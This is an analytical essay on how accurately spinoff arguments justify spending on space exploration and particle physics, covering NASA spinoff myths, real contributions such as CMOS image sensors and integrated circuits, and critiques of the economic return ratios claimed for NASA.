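# Spinoff arguments for space exploration and particle physics, and how accurate they are

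## What a spinoff argument claims and how it can be checked

A spinoff is a product, technique or firm that grew out of a research programme but was not its purpose. Space agencies and particle physics laboratories often point to spinoffs when they defend their budgets, because a Moon landing or a new particle has no market price. The usual examples are new materials, medical scanners and the World Wide Web, which began at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. A spinoff argument concludes from examples like these that the programme was worth what it cost, and that the next one will be too.

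The spinoff argument is nearly as old as the American space programme. In *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment*, a paper for a 1985 workshop, Henry Hertzfeld wrote that Congress had economic benefits in mind when it created NASA in 1958, though a much stronger motive was the shock of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union had launched the year before. By the 1970s NASA was paying consultants to estimate the dollar value of its byproducts. Most of the methods for checking a spinoff argument come from those studies, from economists' later criticism of them, and from a review of American energy research that faced the same problems.

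People often use "spinoff" and "spillover" interchangeably. *Research Funding as an Investment* (1986), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, uses both terms for unintended byproducts. Distinguishing them is more useful. A spillover is a benefit from research that goes to people or firms who did not pay for it. If a contractor turns a spacecraft part into a patented pump and charges hospitals everything the pump is worth to them, the pump is a spinoff but creates hardly any spillover. When a company sets out to develop a better plastic and its rivals learn from it, there is a spillover but no spinoff, because the plastic was the intended product. Economists have measured spillovers far more successfully than spinoffs. The Office of Technology Assessment cited work by the economist Edwin Mansfield on 37 industrial innovations, in which the median return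 was about 25 percent a year to the firm that paid and close to 70 percent to society as a whole. The gap is mostly spillover, and it is not evidence about spinoffs from rockets.

### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

Spinoff arguments tend to merge three claims. The general claim is that research has benefits nobody planned. The attribution claim is that a particular programme produced a particular benefit. The funding claim is that the next programme deserves money because it will produce similar benefits. A person can accept the general claim and many attributions and still have no reason to fund the next accelerator.

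Evidence for the general claim has to be statistical, and it is hard to get because other factors can affect both research and innovation. Regions with more university research also have more innovation, but Jaffe, Shupp and Tartari (2025), in *Real Effects of Academic Research Revisited*, point out that Silicon Valley's good weather might attract both talented professors and talented firms, even if neither group helped the other. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, addressed this kind of problem by examining the postwar appropriations of five large US agencies and isolating changes in research funding that were largely unanticipated and had no obvious link to other influences on the economy. They then tracked business productivity, roughly the output that firms get from a given amount of labour and machinery, for up to 15 years after each change.

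More money for nondefence research raised productivity, most clearly after 8 to 15 years. By their estimates, a 1 percent increase in the stock of nondefence government research raises output by about 0.06 percent. That stock has averaged 3.9 percent of GDP, so an extra dollar of it goes with about $1.50 of extra output a year (0.06 divided by 0.039), a return of about 150 percent. Different methods give returns of 140 to 210 percent. Government research accounts for about a fifth of postwar productivity growth in business.

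The result is an average over everything the agencies did, and Fieldhouse and Mertens say their approach cannot show the effects of individual programmes. Space advocates may still be tempted to quote it, because most of the added money in those nondefence budget changes went to NASA. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found little sign that defence research raised productivity within 15 years, which suggests that different kinds of research can affect productivity differently.

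Checking an attribution requires historical evidence of who had the idea, who paid for the work, when this happened, and who else was close to the same invention. A national rate of return cannot show whether a particular scanner came from work on a particular accelerator.

The funding claim is a forecast of the return on additional spending, and past averages are a poor guide to it. In 1991 Mansfield estimated that society earned 28 percent a year on academic research, and the administration of George H. W. Bush used the figure to support larger budgets for basic research. Philip Webre (1993), in *A Review of Edwin Mansfield's Estimate of the Rate of Return*, a memorandum for the Congressional Budget Office, thought the estimate was reasonable but doubted that it could be used this way. Industry draws on well-known scientists, who already have funding, whereas a small change in the budget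 is more likely to affect unknown researchers just starting out, whose return could be higher or lower than 28 percent. Webre also advised policymakers to "substantially discount" the economic case for large technology projects, because most studies of federal research outside universities had found low returns. The newer estimates weaken this second point for nondefence research as a whole, but his doubt about relying on an average still applies to any single project.

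### Four tests

Four tests help with a particular case: origin, counterfactual, cost and comparison.

Checking a spinoff's origin means asking whether the programme created it at all. Agencies also buy inventions, improve them, test them under harsh conditions and make them famous. These contributions may be valuable, but they are not invention. Even with full access to the records, the origin can remain unclear. The National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001), which examined 22 years of work at the US Department of Energy, calls determining the department's contribution perhaps its hardest analytic problem. Industry and other public bodies had usually contributed too, and in most cases the report found no reliable way to quantify the department's share.

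The counterfactual is what would have happened without the programme. Somebody else would probably have come up with most inventions later, so the useful quantity is how many years the programme brought an invention forward. Mathematica's *Quantifying the Benefits to the National Economy from Secondary Applications* (1976), a study for NASA, based its method on this premise. Its analysts asked technical experts outside the agency how much NASA had speeded up four technologies. Because the answers varied, they calculated the benefits three times, using a minimum, a maximum and a cautious "probable" speed-up. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation*, similarly asked companies which of their new products they could not have developed without substantial delay if there had been no recent academic research. The firms guessed that they would have reached the same innovations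 anyway after about nine years on average, and he stopped counting benefits after eight. The National Research Council assumed five years, except in rare cases where it seemed reasonable to think the technology would never have appeared.

These are all experts' judgements about a history that did not happen, so they are weak evidence, and an engineer who worked in the field may have a stake in the answer. But ignoring the question of when the technology would have arrived otherwise also means guessing that it never would have.

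It is difficult to decide which costs to count when calculating the ratio of benefits to costs. Hertzfeld listed four candidates: the cost of transferring the technology to industry, the cost of the research project behind it, the cost of a group of related projects, and the agency's entire spending. Analysts who count only the transfer cost reason that the space mission's budget would have covered the original development anyway, so the public would have gained nothing extra without the transfer work. This is a fair way to judge a technology transfer office, but it is circular as a defence of the mission because it treats the mission's own budget as already settled.

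Comparison means considering what the same money would have done if spent elsewhere, whether on the byproduct itself or on other research. The general claim that government research has high returns works against the people who most like to quote it. If those returns are usually as high as Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate, a laboratory that asks for a billion dollars has to be compared with other laboratories whose work would also have had spillovers.

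### From a gross value to a credited one

A short formula puts the counterfactual and the question of credit together:

credited benefit = yearly value × years brought forward × the programme's share of the cause

The first two terms follow from Mathematica's reasoning, which compares the stream of benefits that began when the invention arrived with the stream that would have begun some years later without the programme. Once both streams are running at the same level they cancel out, leaving the yearly value over the years in between. That yearly value should itself be the difference between the invention and the next-best alternative. The National Research Council required this comparison for each technology, so a new kind of coal plant got credit only for its improvement over a state-of-the-art plant, not over an average old one.

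If the years brought forward already describe what this one programme added, the share is 1, and a lower share would discount the benefit twice. A share below 1 applies when the estimate covers a joint effort. If three partners were each indispensable, each could truthfully say that the invention would have come years later without them. But if each then claimed the full benefit, it would be counted three times. Dividing the credit avoids this, although there is no economic law for how to divide it.

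In a hypothetical case, a space agency spends $2 billion on a telescope. To keep the detectors cold, its engineers help design a small cooler that is later used in hospital scanners. Hospitals buy $400 million worth a year for 20 years. In its brochure, the agency gives the total, $8 billion, and says the telescope has paid for itself four times over.

Without the new cooler, hospitals would have gone on using an older type that worked less well and cost more to run. The improvement, net of the cost of making the coolers, is worth $100 million a year. Other firms were working on the same idea, and specialists think the effort behind the cooler brought it forward by three years, so the benefit of that effort is $300 million. The agency, a university group and the manufacturer shared the effort. With a third of the credit, the agency can claim $100 million, an eightieth of the figure in the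 brochure. If those three years fall 11, 12 and 13 years after the agency spent the money, discounting at 5 percent a year reduces the claim to about $56 million at the time of spending.

Leaving discounting aside, if the agency spent $20 million on the cooler, the credited benefit is five dollars for each dollar spent on the cooler, or five cents for each dollar spent on the whole telescope. Both ratios are correct, so an advocate and a critic could each truthfully cite a different one. The cooler should also be compared with other ways to get the same benefit. If a $20 million grant to a maker of medical equipment would have gained the same three years, the cooler is no reason to build a telescope, though astronomy may be an excellent one.

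The result depends heavily on the least certain number. If that number is 15 years instead of three, the agency's credit rises to $500 million. A serious estimate therefore has to be a range, as Mathematica's was.

### Spending that circulates and knowledge that stays

A research programme affects the economy in two ways that are easy to confuse. First, it pays people, who spend their wages at businesses unconnected to the research. Economists summarise this effect with a multiplier, the change in total economic output for each dollar spent. Second, the programme may produce knowledge that lets firms make more or better products from the same labour and materials.

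Research spending does circulate money through the economy, but that is hardly an argument for research. Hertzfeld noted that the short-term multipliers of space spending are much like those of any other government spending, or of a tax cut, and that the effect lasts only as long as the government keeps paying, whereas nobody can take knowledge away once people have it and use it. The National Research Council refused to count jobs or economic stimulus. It argued that an equal sum spent on something else would have had similar effects, and that in an economy near full employment the authorities who set interest rates and budgets would offset the stimulus. The second reason is weaker in a deep recession, when many workers would otherwise be idle, but the first still holds, because building a road or a school would also have employed them.

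### Why lists of successes mislead

Agencies usually present spinoffs as a list, which can mislead because of how the items were chosen, even if every item is accurate. Hertzfeld observed that analysts with limited time study only a few technologies, usually the "winners", and leave out failures and harmful side effects. Mathematica deliberately picked four cases in which people widely acknowledged NASA's role and large benefits seemed likely, and it warned that nobody could infer the total benefit from spinoffs from them.

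A list of spinoffs leaves out the inventions that found no commercial use, and patents give some idea of how many there are. The Office of Technology Assessment reported Hertzfeld's figures, according to which firms had put 54 of NASA's licensed patents to commercial use by 1979. That is enough for a long list, but NASA owned more than 3,500 patents, so the success rate was about 1.5 percent. "Commercial use" meant only that a firm had used the invention or put it on sale, whether or not it made a profit. A long list may therefore show little more than that an organisation is large and old.

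A few successes can pay for all the other projects in a research programme. In the energy review, the National Research Council included failed projects among its cases and found that the efficiency programmes had yielded about $30 billion in net economic benefits, while all the efficiency research over 22 years had cost roughly $7 billion. Most of the benefit came from three fairly modest projects on buildings. Someone who saw only those three would badly misjudge the typical project, but the calculation was fair because the committee compared the winners' benefits with the whole budget, including the money spent on failures.

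### The Office of Technology Assessment's doubts

In the mid-1980s a task force of the US House of Representatives asked whether Congress could treat research as an investment and choose among programmes by their expected return. The Office of Technology Assessment answered in 1986 that the idea was "valid conceptually" but of little practical use. Economists had found strong returns on private research, but weak, inconsistent or no returns on most federal research, except in fields such as agriculture and aeronautics where the aim was to make an industry more productive. The Office also gave reasons to think that better data would not fix the method. The studies measured the average return on past spending, while Congress had to decide about additional spending. Much federal research served defence, health or space exploration, which have no market price. No dependable formula linked research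 spending to later economic gain, which also depended on taxes, patents, capital markets and foreign competition.

The report also distinguished risk from uncertainty, following the economist Frank Knight. Under risk, a decision-maker can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability, as an insurer does, while under uncertainty even the list is unavailable. Investment models need that list, and basic research is an almost pure case of uncertainty. Research managers in industry seemed to have reached the same view on their own. Although they had profit as a clear goal, they told the agency that they distrusted such models and relied on judgement, above all for basic research.

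The statistical part of this verdict is dated. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) defend the high returns on nondefence research against the wider literature. Their estimates come from changes in appropriations, so they are closer to what Congress was asking about than the averages available in 1986. But they still cover nondefence research as a whole, so they would be of almost no use to a committee choosing between a space station and a particle collider.

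## Tang, Teflon, Velcro and NASA's real product spinoffs

Tang, Teflon and Velcro are the products people most often credit to NASA, but NASA invented none of them. On a web page of corrections archived in January 2009, NASA says that they "are not spinoffs of the Space Program".

General Foods developed Tang, a powdered orange drink, in 1957 and was selling it in supermarkets by 1959. The astronaut John Glenn took it into orbit in 1962. DuPont chemists studying refrigerants made Teflon by accident in 1938, twenty years before NASA was founded, and according to Invention & Technology's *Nasa Spinoffs* (2008), the Manhattan Project was using it during the Second World War. The Swiss engineer George de Mestral invented Velcro in the 1940s after examining the hooks on burrs that had stuck to his dog's fur or, in another version of the story, to his trousers. Apollo astronauts later used Velcro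 to stop their equipment floating away.

NASA made these products famous. Tang had sold poorly before Glenn's flight. The Museum of Flight's *Debunking NASA Space Spin-off Myths* describes how space-themed commercials in the 1960s and 1970s linked it with the bravery of astronauts. The American Scholar's *The NASA You Never Hear About* suggests that the Tang myth has lasted because it is easy to understand, since Tang is the same drink on Earth and in space. Real spinoffs are usually harder to recognise, because NASA often contributed a component or an improvement to somebody else's product.

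NASA did not invent Teflon, but its use of Teflon did lead to one such spinoff. For the Apollo spacesuits, NASA needed a tough, flexible fabric that would not burn, so it developed a cloth of woven glass fibre coated with Teflon. *Giant Leaps in Innovation* (Bandari, 2019), a press release from the American Institute of Physics, counts 140 structures with roofs of the same material, including a football stadium in Qatar.

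### Products NASA improved

NASA was involved with cordless tools, smoke detectors and quartz clocks, but only after they had been invented. Black & Decker unveiled the first cordless power tool in 1961. A few years later, the aerospace company Martin Marietta hired it to design tools for NASA, including a wrench that turned bolts in orbit without spinning the astronaut and a battery-powered drill for taking samples on the Moon. Bandari reports that Black & Decker found a way to make the best use of the drill motor's power, and later built on this work for cordless medical instruments and the Dustbuster, a small vacuum cleaner. NASA's demanding order therefore helped to pay for better motors. Black & Decker already made cordless tools and had its own reasons to want better motors, so the order probably brought them forward by only a few years.

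The first quartz clock dates from 1927. In the late 1960s NASA and a company developed a very accurate one, which was sold for a few years. For Skylab, the American space station of the 1970s, NASA made a smoke detector with adjustable sensitivity. Honeywell sold a version that people could make less sensitive while cooking, to avoid false alarms. By 2007 neither product was available. NASA could claim at most the advantage each had over an ordinary clock or smoke detector, for as long as people used it.

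NASA says on its corrections page that it did not invent magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), but that scanners have incorporated elements of its technology. The only example it gives is image processing. In the mid-1960s, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed ways to sharpen pictures of the Moon by computer. An MRI scanner uses a strong magnet and radio waves to draw signals from hydrogen atoms in the body, and a computer turns the signals into a picture. Image processing can make that picture clearer, but it does not produce the signals. (Particle physicists make a separate claim about the magnets.) NASA does not specify which techniques the scanner makers adopted or what they would have used otherwise, so there is no basis for estimating the size of NASA's contribution.

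### Temper foam

NASA did fund the development of temper foam, better known as memory foam, because it wanted aircraft seats that were more comfortable and protected people better in a crash. The foam gives way slowly under pressure, so it moulds itself to the body and spreads the load. It also recovers slowly, so it absorbs much of the energy of an impact instead of bouncing the passenger back.

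Accounts agree on the foam's origin but not on its date. The American Scholar gives 1966, Invention & Technology gives 1968, and NASA's own page gives the 1970s. To argue that NASA brought the foam forward by three years, one would need to know when it appeared to within three years.

The foam also came from NASA's research on aircraft, not spacecraft. This contract was for a better aircraft seat, so only the later uses, such as mattresses and pillows, are spinoffs in the strict sense. Those uses may help justify NASA's aeronautics budget, but not going to the Moon. Polyurethane foam was already a common cushioning material, so a manufacturer might well have found a slow-recovering kind without NASA, though perhaps not for some time.

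### The image sensor in phone cameras

In the early 1990s most electronic cameras, including those on spacecraft, used charge-coupled devices, or CCDs. Light frees electrons in each pixel of a CCD. To read the picture, the chip passes this charge from pixel to pixel until it reaches an amplifier at the edge. The charge may be passed along thousands of times, so almost all of the electrons have to move each time, and radiation in space damages the silicon so that it traps some of them. CCDs also need their own manufacturing process and several different voltages, so much of the supporting electronics sits on other chips, which adds weight and uses power that a small probe can hardly spare.

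At JPL, a team under the engineer Eric Fossum put an amplifier inside every pixel, so the charge had to travel only a tiny distance. They used CMOS, the standard process for making computer chips, which let them put the control circuits on the same piece of silicon as the pixels. The result was nearly a complete camera on one chip. It used much less power than a CCD system, which later made it attractive for phones. Dentists also use the technology, and NASA's *Spinoff 2017* (2017) has an entry on it.

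The British engineer Peter Noble described sensors with amplifiers in their pixels in 1968, before JPL worked on them, but chip factories could not yet make them well enough to compete with the CCDs that soon followed. Around 1990 a group at the University of Edinburgh was also building CMOS cameras on single chips, with a simpler and noisier pixel. JPL mainly added a way to move and measure the charge within each pixel that brought the noise down towards the level of a CCD. Since CMOS manufacturing was improving every year and others were already working on the problem, phones would very probably have had CMOS cameras eventually without JPL, but NASA plausibly made good ones available some years sooner.

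JPL's sensor gives NASA a substantial spinoff claim, given how many people own a camera that uses the technology, but advocates tend to exaggerate it. The American Scholar article credits NASA with almost every photograph on Instagram and mentions the cameras that took the first pictures on the surface of Mars in 1976. Those cameras worked on a different principle and predated JPL's sensor by more than a decade.

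### Apollo and the integrated circuit

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines transistors and other components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958. Slomovic (1988) notes in *Anteing Up*, a paper on the government's role in microelectronics, that Kilby had no government funding, although he knew the military was interested. In 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor filed a patent for a version that was much easier to mass-produce, because a metal pattern on the chip replaced wires that workers had to attach by hand. Fairchild introduced its first commercial chip in March 1961, two months before President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing to Congress. Apollo's contribution was to buy so many chips so early that it helped turn a risky new product into an industry.

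NASA needed to fit a guidance computer into two cubic feet of a spacecraft. In 1962 the first working version, built from transistors and magnetic cores, filled six refrigerator-sized cabinets. *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019) describes how Eldon Hall, who led the design at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had an engineer buy some of Fairchild's chips to "see if they are real". A hundred arrived within days, at $43.50 each. A computer built with them was expected to be smaller and run 2.5 times as fast, and NASA approved the change, although rival computer makers objected that nobody had shown the chips to be reliable.

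Hall responded by using a single type of chip for all the computer's logic, a simple gate with three transistors and four resistors. This wasted many of the transistors but let his engineers test one part in very large numbers. *Case History of the Apollo Guidance Computer* (Hall, 1966) says that if more than one chip in a batch of 5,000 failed because its metal had corroded, the whole batch was supposed to go back. After 221 million chip-hours of operation, four chips had failed, one of them from a batch that had broken this rule but was accepted because the schedule was tight. Hall wrote the paper for a NATO research group in Europe, so what Apollo learned from testing also reached engineers elsewhere.

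Apollo's orders also pushed Fairchild to make chips in large numbers. In 1963 the company could hardly keep up with demand, partly because a long stretch in a very hot furnace damaged the silicon. A technician suggested growing layers of silicon on the wafer, a method engineers had recently developed for transistors. The yield of good chips rose more than 25-fold, which implies that fewer than 4 in 100 had been usable before.

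Laws reports that the Apollo computer project consumed 60 percent of American chip production in 1963, and a NASA history page says 60 percent of the world's supply. Sixty percent could be right as a share of the number of chips, if other customers paid far more for each one, but it cannot be right as a share of the money spent. The first generation of Apollo computers used nearly 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total, while Slomovic puts total American shipments at $16 million for 1963 alone.

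The most important of those customers was the Air Force. It wanted its new nuclear missile, Minuteman II, to fly farther with the same payload, which meant either redesigning the propulsion or making the guidance electronics lighter. Shortly after NASA announced in 1962 that it would use integrated circuits, the Air Force did the same, and Texas Instruments won a contract to design 22 types. By 1965, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single consumer of chips.

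The Air Force made a bolder version of the claim NASA's admirers make. In the foreword to Air Force Systems Command's mid-1960s report *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, General B. A. Schriever attributes the "birth and explosive growth" of integrated circuits to Defense Department policy, Air Force management and the response of industry. He was wrong about the birth, because Kilby had no government money and, as the same report acknowledges, Fairchild developed its first circuits without government support. The armed services had been paying for other ways to shrink electronics.

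His claim about the growth was better supported. By Slomovic's figures, the federal government bought every integrated circuit shipped in 1962, 94 percent by value in 1963 and 72 percent in 1965. Its share fell to 37 percent in 1968, although it was spending more than ever, because private demand had grown faster. Early buyers paid high prices while manufacturers learned to make the chips cheaply. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reports that many chips had cost over $100 at first, and that industrial customers could by then buy some for a dollar.

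Credit for bringing chips into volume production is hard to divide between Apollo and Minuteman. If either programme would have been enough on its own, removing only one would have changed little, but removing both might have delayed the industry by years. The credit each programme gets when judged separately can therefore add up to less than the two earned together, instead of more.

Apollo's separate contribution was probably to bring volume production forward by a year or so and show sceptical customers that the chips worked. It may also have affected who made them. Fairchild supplied most of the chips for the first Apollo computers. Paul Ceruzzi, a Smithsonian historian whom Laws quotes, calls the contract "a major factor" in the transformation of Silicon Valley, though not the only one. The effect did not last long. The second generation of Apollo computers used 800,000 chips, while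 one commercial customer, Burroughs, was planning to buy 20 million from Fairchild for its mainframes. By then the leading chip makers had little interest in Apollo's exacting orders, and Philco-Ford made most of the 800,000.

### How *Spinoff* chooses its entries

NASA has published *Spinoff*, a collection of its byproducts, every year since 1976. *The American Scholar* traces it to pressure from members of the House science committee, who thought the agency was doing too little to publicise the practical uses of its work. The first issue had 56 items, including a new kind of sewage plant, after one congressman had told NASA's leaders to get involved in problems like waste treatment. The purpose has not changed much. When Jim Bridenstine was NASA's administrator, he told *The American Scholar*, "We put that together really for the Hill," meaning Congress.

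NASA's *Spinoff 2026* (2026), the fiftieth edition, counts more than 2,400 technologies that "benefited from NASA inventions, funding, research, and expertise", an average of about 48 a year. Bandari's press release gives a figure of nearly 2,000 a year, apparently a running total mistaken for an annual one.

The 2026 definition of a spinoff lists eight ways to qualify, any one of which is enough. As most people would expect, a product qualifies if a company first designed it for NASA, licensed a NASA patent for it, or developed it under a NASA contract. But it also qualifies if NASA staff or facilities contributed significantly to testing it, if the factory uses NASA technology, if the founder learned the trade as a NASA employee, or if the developers used NASA's data or software. *Be in Spinoff*, an older NASA invitation to companies, set the same threshold of "one or more", and NASA's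 *Spinoff Criteria*, from 2007, also accepted NASA technology that had merely modified the design of an existing product.

The criteria don't cover what would have happened without NASA or how large its contribution was. Paul Fisher's Space Pen could arguably qualify because NASA tested it for about two years, although Fisher developed it with his own money and the Museum of Flight lists it among the myths. The 2026 edition features a company that uses satellite data to help anglers find fish. It also has an entry on nitinol, a metal that returns to its original shape when heated. The Naval Ordnance Laboratory discovered nitinol's properties in 1959. NASA tested the alloy extensively in the late 1960s and published a paper in 1972, which a manufacturer later used as the basis for its products. Nitinol had already featured in the 1979 and 2015 editions. The total therefore counts stories about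 uses of NASA's work, some of which share the same technology.

The stories come largely from people with something to gain. The 2007 criteria page invites companies to report their successes, and the 2026 edition warns that its accounts rest on information from the companies and that NASA does not confirm their performance claims. A small team of writers and editors also looks for connections that companies have forgotten. In 2016, the team found that NASA had helped John Deere develop self-driving tractors.

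The rules can also leave out real benefits. NASA's *Spinoff Frequently Asked Questions* reserves the word "spinoff" for commercial products, so a technique that restored fire-damaged artwork but wasn't being sold counted only as a "success". Daniel Lockney, who runs the technology transfer programme that produces *Spinoff*, avoids estimating how many jobs the spinoffs have created. He told The American Scholar that NASA has usually supplied a component or an improvement, and asked "how much credit can we take for it?" if another company then sells the device.

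## NASA's claims of dollars returned per dollar spent

Lockney avoids putting a number on NASA's spinoffs, but others have been giving figures for the return on the whole agency for more than fifty years. UT News' opinion piece *Anniversary Shows Us That NASA and Space Exploration Are Worth Their Costs* (2014) puts the benefit at $8 to $10 per dollar spent, without naming a source. In an online question titled *Does NASA have a high ROI*, Mike quotes a range of $7 to $14 and asks where it came from. Ellen Stofan, then NASA's chief scientist, said on the radio in 2016 that a report had put the return at $4. Keith Cowing, who edits the website NASA Watch, asked her and NASA's press office which report she meant, and had received no answer three weeks later.

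The best-known ratios, of seven or more, come from two 1970s studies that tried to measure the effect of research on national productivity. NASA's recent figures, which work out to about three to one, are based on tracking its spending through the economy and don't include the value of its discoveries.

### Seven to one

The Midwest Research Institute in Kansas City produced its study in November 1971. Its analysts took the growth in American productivity and subtracted the part that extra capital and labour could explain. They then subtracted estimates for changes in education, health, demography, the length of the working week and economies of scale. They credited everything left over to research, although this remainder also included the effects of measurement errors and omitted factors. They fitted a line between the remainder and past research spending, which implied that a dollar of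 research returned slightly more than seven dollars of output over the next 18 years.

This was an average for all American research, public and private. NASA entered the calculation only at the last step, when the analysts assumed that its research paid as well as the average and gave it a share of the total in proportion to its spending. *R+D Payback Studies* (Sheppardson 1988), a post to an online discussion group, reproduces a summary published by NASA. According to the summary, the $25 billion spent on civilian space research from 1959 to 1969 had returned $52 billion by 1970 and would return $181 billion by 1987. Hertzfeld gives $207 billion on $29 billion, perhaps in a different year's prices. Either way, the ratio is a little over seven and the annual rate of return is 33 percent.

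The $7 figure is therefore not evidence about NASA. If the Apollo programme had produced no useful knowledge, the national average would have been somewhat lower, and the Institute would still have credited NASA with that average. Pike (1995), in *NASA Technological Spinoff Fables*, complained that people cited such studies as having "concluded" something that they had "assumed". AEI (2025), a Washington think tank, published an article putting the benefits of research in general at $5 per dollar. Multiplying NASA's budget by five would repeat the Midwest analysts' assumption that NASA's research earns the average return.

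### The Chase equation

NASA then hired a forecasting firm, Chase Econometric Associates, which did try to measure the agency's research separately. (Pike's complaint covers this study too, but there he was mistaken.) Evans (1976), in *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending*, used a regression, a statistical method that looks for the combination of factors that best matches past changes in some quantity. The quantity here was the yearly growth in the economy's full-capacity output, after removing the part due to more labour and capital. With annual data from 1960 to 1974, the best match was roughly:

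productivity growth = −1.81 + 0.426 × NASA research + 0.074 × other research + terms for industry mix and spare capacity

Both research terms measure spending as a share of national output. They are spread over earlier years, so that the effect of a dollar starts after two years, peaks after five and is complete by the eighth. Taken at face value, the results imply that a dollar of NASA research raised productivity nearly six times as much as a dollar of other research. This is hard to believe, because NASA itself estimated that it spent 91 percent of its budget on development and only 9 percent on basic research.

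Evans used the equation to calculate the effect of spending an extra $1 billion in 1975 only. Output would first rise in 1979, by $0.26 billion. The gain would grow each year to $4.26 billion in 1984 and then stay at that level permanently. The rate of return, which is the interest rate at which these future gains are worth exactly what they cost, was 43 percent. If the gains ended in 1984, the rate would still be 38 percent, because later gains add little value at such high interest rates.

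The "14 to 1" comes from adding up the same gains:

0.26 + 0.96 + 1.90 + 2.88 + 3.74 + 4.26 = 14.00

If the equation is correct, a dollar spent in 1975 would have added $14 of output by the end of 1984. That total depends on the year in which the count stops. Stopping in 1980 gives $1.22, and continuing to 1994 gives more than $56. None of these totals is discounted, so a dollar of output in 1984 counts as much as a dollar spent in 1975.

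The study's most quoted result, which was larger still, came from putting the equation into Chase's model of the whole economy. In that model, higher productivity lowers prices, so people can afford more and firms hire workers to supply them. Evans simulated raising NASA's research spending by $1 billion a year, in 1958 prices, from 1975 to 1984. That was about $1.9 billion in 1975 prices, more than half of NASA's budget at the time. In the simulation, national output was $23 billion a year higher by 1984, or about 2 percent.

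The $23 billion was the gain in a single year, after ten years of extra spending, but Pike found supporters of the space programme quoting it as $23 back for every dollar. Over the decade, the model gave $83 billion of extra output for $10 billion of spending, a ratio of 8.3 to 1, which also leaves out everything after 1984. The same equation can therefore give a return of about $8, $14 or $23 per dollar, depending on which years are counted.

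### What the auditors found

Senator William Proxmire asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to review the study. GAO's *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977) called the study useful as exploratory research, but found that Chase "did not prove convincingly" that the benefits were as large as stated. Of the $23 billion forecast, $21 billion came from improved technology and productivity, and so depended on the 0.426 in the equation. The other $2 billion was the ordinary effect of higher government spending.

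According to Hertzfeld, the auditors found the equation very unstable. Evans had expected this kind of criticism and had calculated sixty versions of the equation, including one with every change his critics wanted. He reported that NASA's effect stayed about the same. Hertzfeld saw the sixty versions as a search for the equation that looked best, and said Chase had poorly documented why it preferred that one.

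Sixty versions could not have settled the matter, because they all used the same 15 years. From those 15 data points, Chase had to estimate a constant, the effects of four factors and the timing of the research effects. NASA's budget rose and fell only once in the period, so anything else in the economy that rose and fell at a suitable time could be mistaken for an effect of NASA's research. That research was also only about a quarter of a percent of national output, which is less than the error in measuring that output.

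In 1980 NASA asked Chase to repeat the work with a longer data series. Chase could not repeat it exactly, because the government had since revised the statistics, and a closer look showed that some of the original variables did not measure what Chase had thought. This time the effect of NASA's research was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, also at NASA's request, estimated the effect of space research on productivity industry by industry. The estimated effect was positive in 3 industries, indistinguishable from zero in 16 and negative in 33. The Bureau attributed these results partly to the study period, which began at an economic peak and ended in a slump, and did not conclude that space research makes factories less productive.

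The effect could have been real but too small for these methods to detect. Still, the repeat study removed the main support for the figures of 43 percent, fourteen and twenty-three, which people continued to quote.

Counting the sales of spinoffs gives a much lower ratio. In 1989 the Chapman Research Group added up the sales and savings from technologies that had appeared in NASA's *Spinoff* between 1978 and 1986. Pike reports a total of more than $21 billion, of which only about $5 billion came from products, processes or companies that would not have existed without NASA's technology. NASA had spent over $54 billion in those years, so Pike put the return at ten cents on the dollar. His ratio is also crude. Sales overstate the benefit because making the products costs money, and the total leaves out anything sold after 1986. Still, corrections would have to raise the ratio seventyfold to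 reach seven dollars.

### Where the $75.6 billion comes from

NASA now uses a different kind of number, the economic output estimated in its impact studies. *NASA Publishes Economic Impact Report; Jim Bridenstine Quoted* (Sybert, 2023) gives $64.3 billion for fiscal 2019, and NASA's *For less than half a penny of every tax dollar* gives $71.2 billion for fiscal 2021. For fiscal 2023, the estimate is $75.6 billion, along with 304,803 jobs. NASA's budget that year was $25.4 billion, so ZME Science's *NASA Made $76 Billion for the US Economy in 2023* called the result "a remarkable return on investment". In all three years, the estimated output was about three times NASA's budget.

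Zelalem, Drucker and Sonmez calculated the 2023 figures at the University of Illinois Chicago in *NASA Economic Impact Study*, using an input-output model, a table of what industries buy from one another. They entered $3.5 billion in pay for NASA's own staff and $23.3 billion in purchases, a total of $26.8 billion, which was slightly more than the year's budget. They did not enter anything NASA had learned or invented. They then traced the money through NASA's own activity, its contractors and their suppliers, and the shops, restaurants and landlords that all these workers pay.

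Zelalem and colleagues write that NASA "supported" jobs, not that it created them, because its spending often sustains jobs that already exist. They also found at least 16 additional jobs for each NASA employee, but this count includes the contractors' own workers, so it would rise if NASA moved its engineers onto a contractor's payroll to do the same work. For the Moon to Mars campaign, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon and eventually send them to Mars, the figure is nearly 25 because the campaign relies more heavily on contractors.

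### A pyramid in the desert

Suppose the government pays a builder $100 million for a concrete pyramid that nobody will ever see. The builder spends $40 million on supplies, and the remaining $60 million becomes wages and profits. The suppliers divide their $40 million in the same proportions, and so do their own suppliers. Sales along the whole chain add up to 100 + 40 + 16 and so on, or about $167 million. Wages and profits add up to $100 million, because everything the government paid ends up as somebody's income.

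These people then spend 40 percent of their income on newly made American goods, and the rest goes on taxes, savings and imports. Their $40 million of shopping sets off a smaller chain of the same kind, which creates more income and more shopping. The total is:

output = $100 million ÷ 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = $278 million

The pyramid has "generated" $2.78 for each dollar spent. NASA's figure, $75.6 billion in output from $26.8 billion in spending, works out to $2.82. The percentages in the example are hypothetical, and different ones would change the ratio, but it could never fall below one because the government's own payment counts as output. Building a space telescope instead would change the percentages a little, but the ratio would be the same whether or not the telescope worked.

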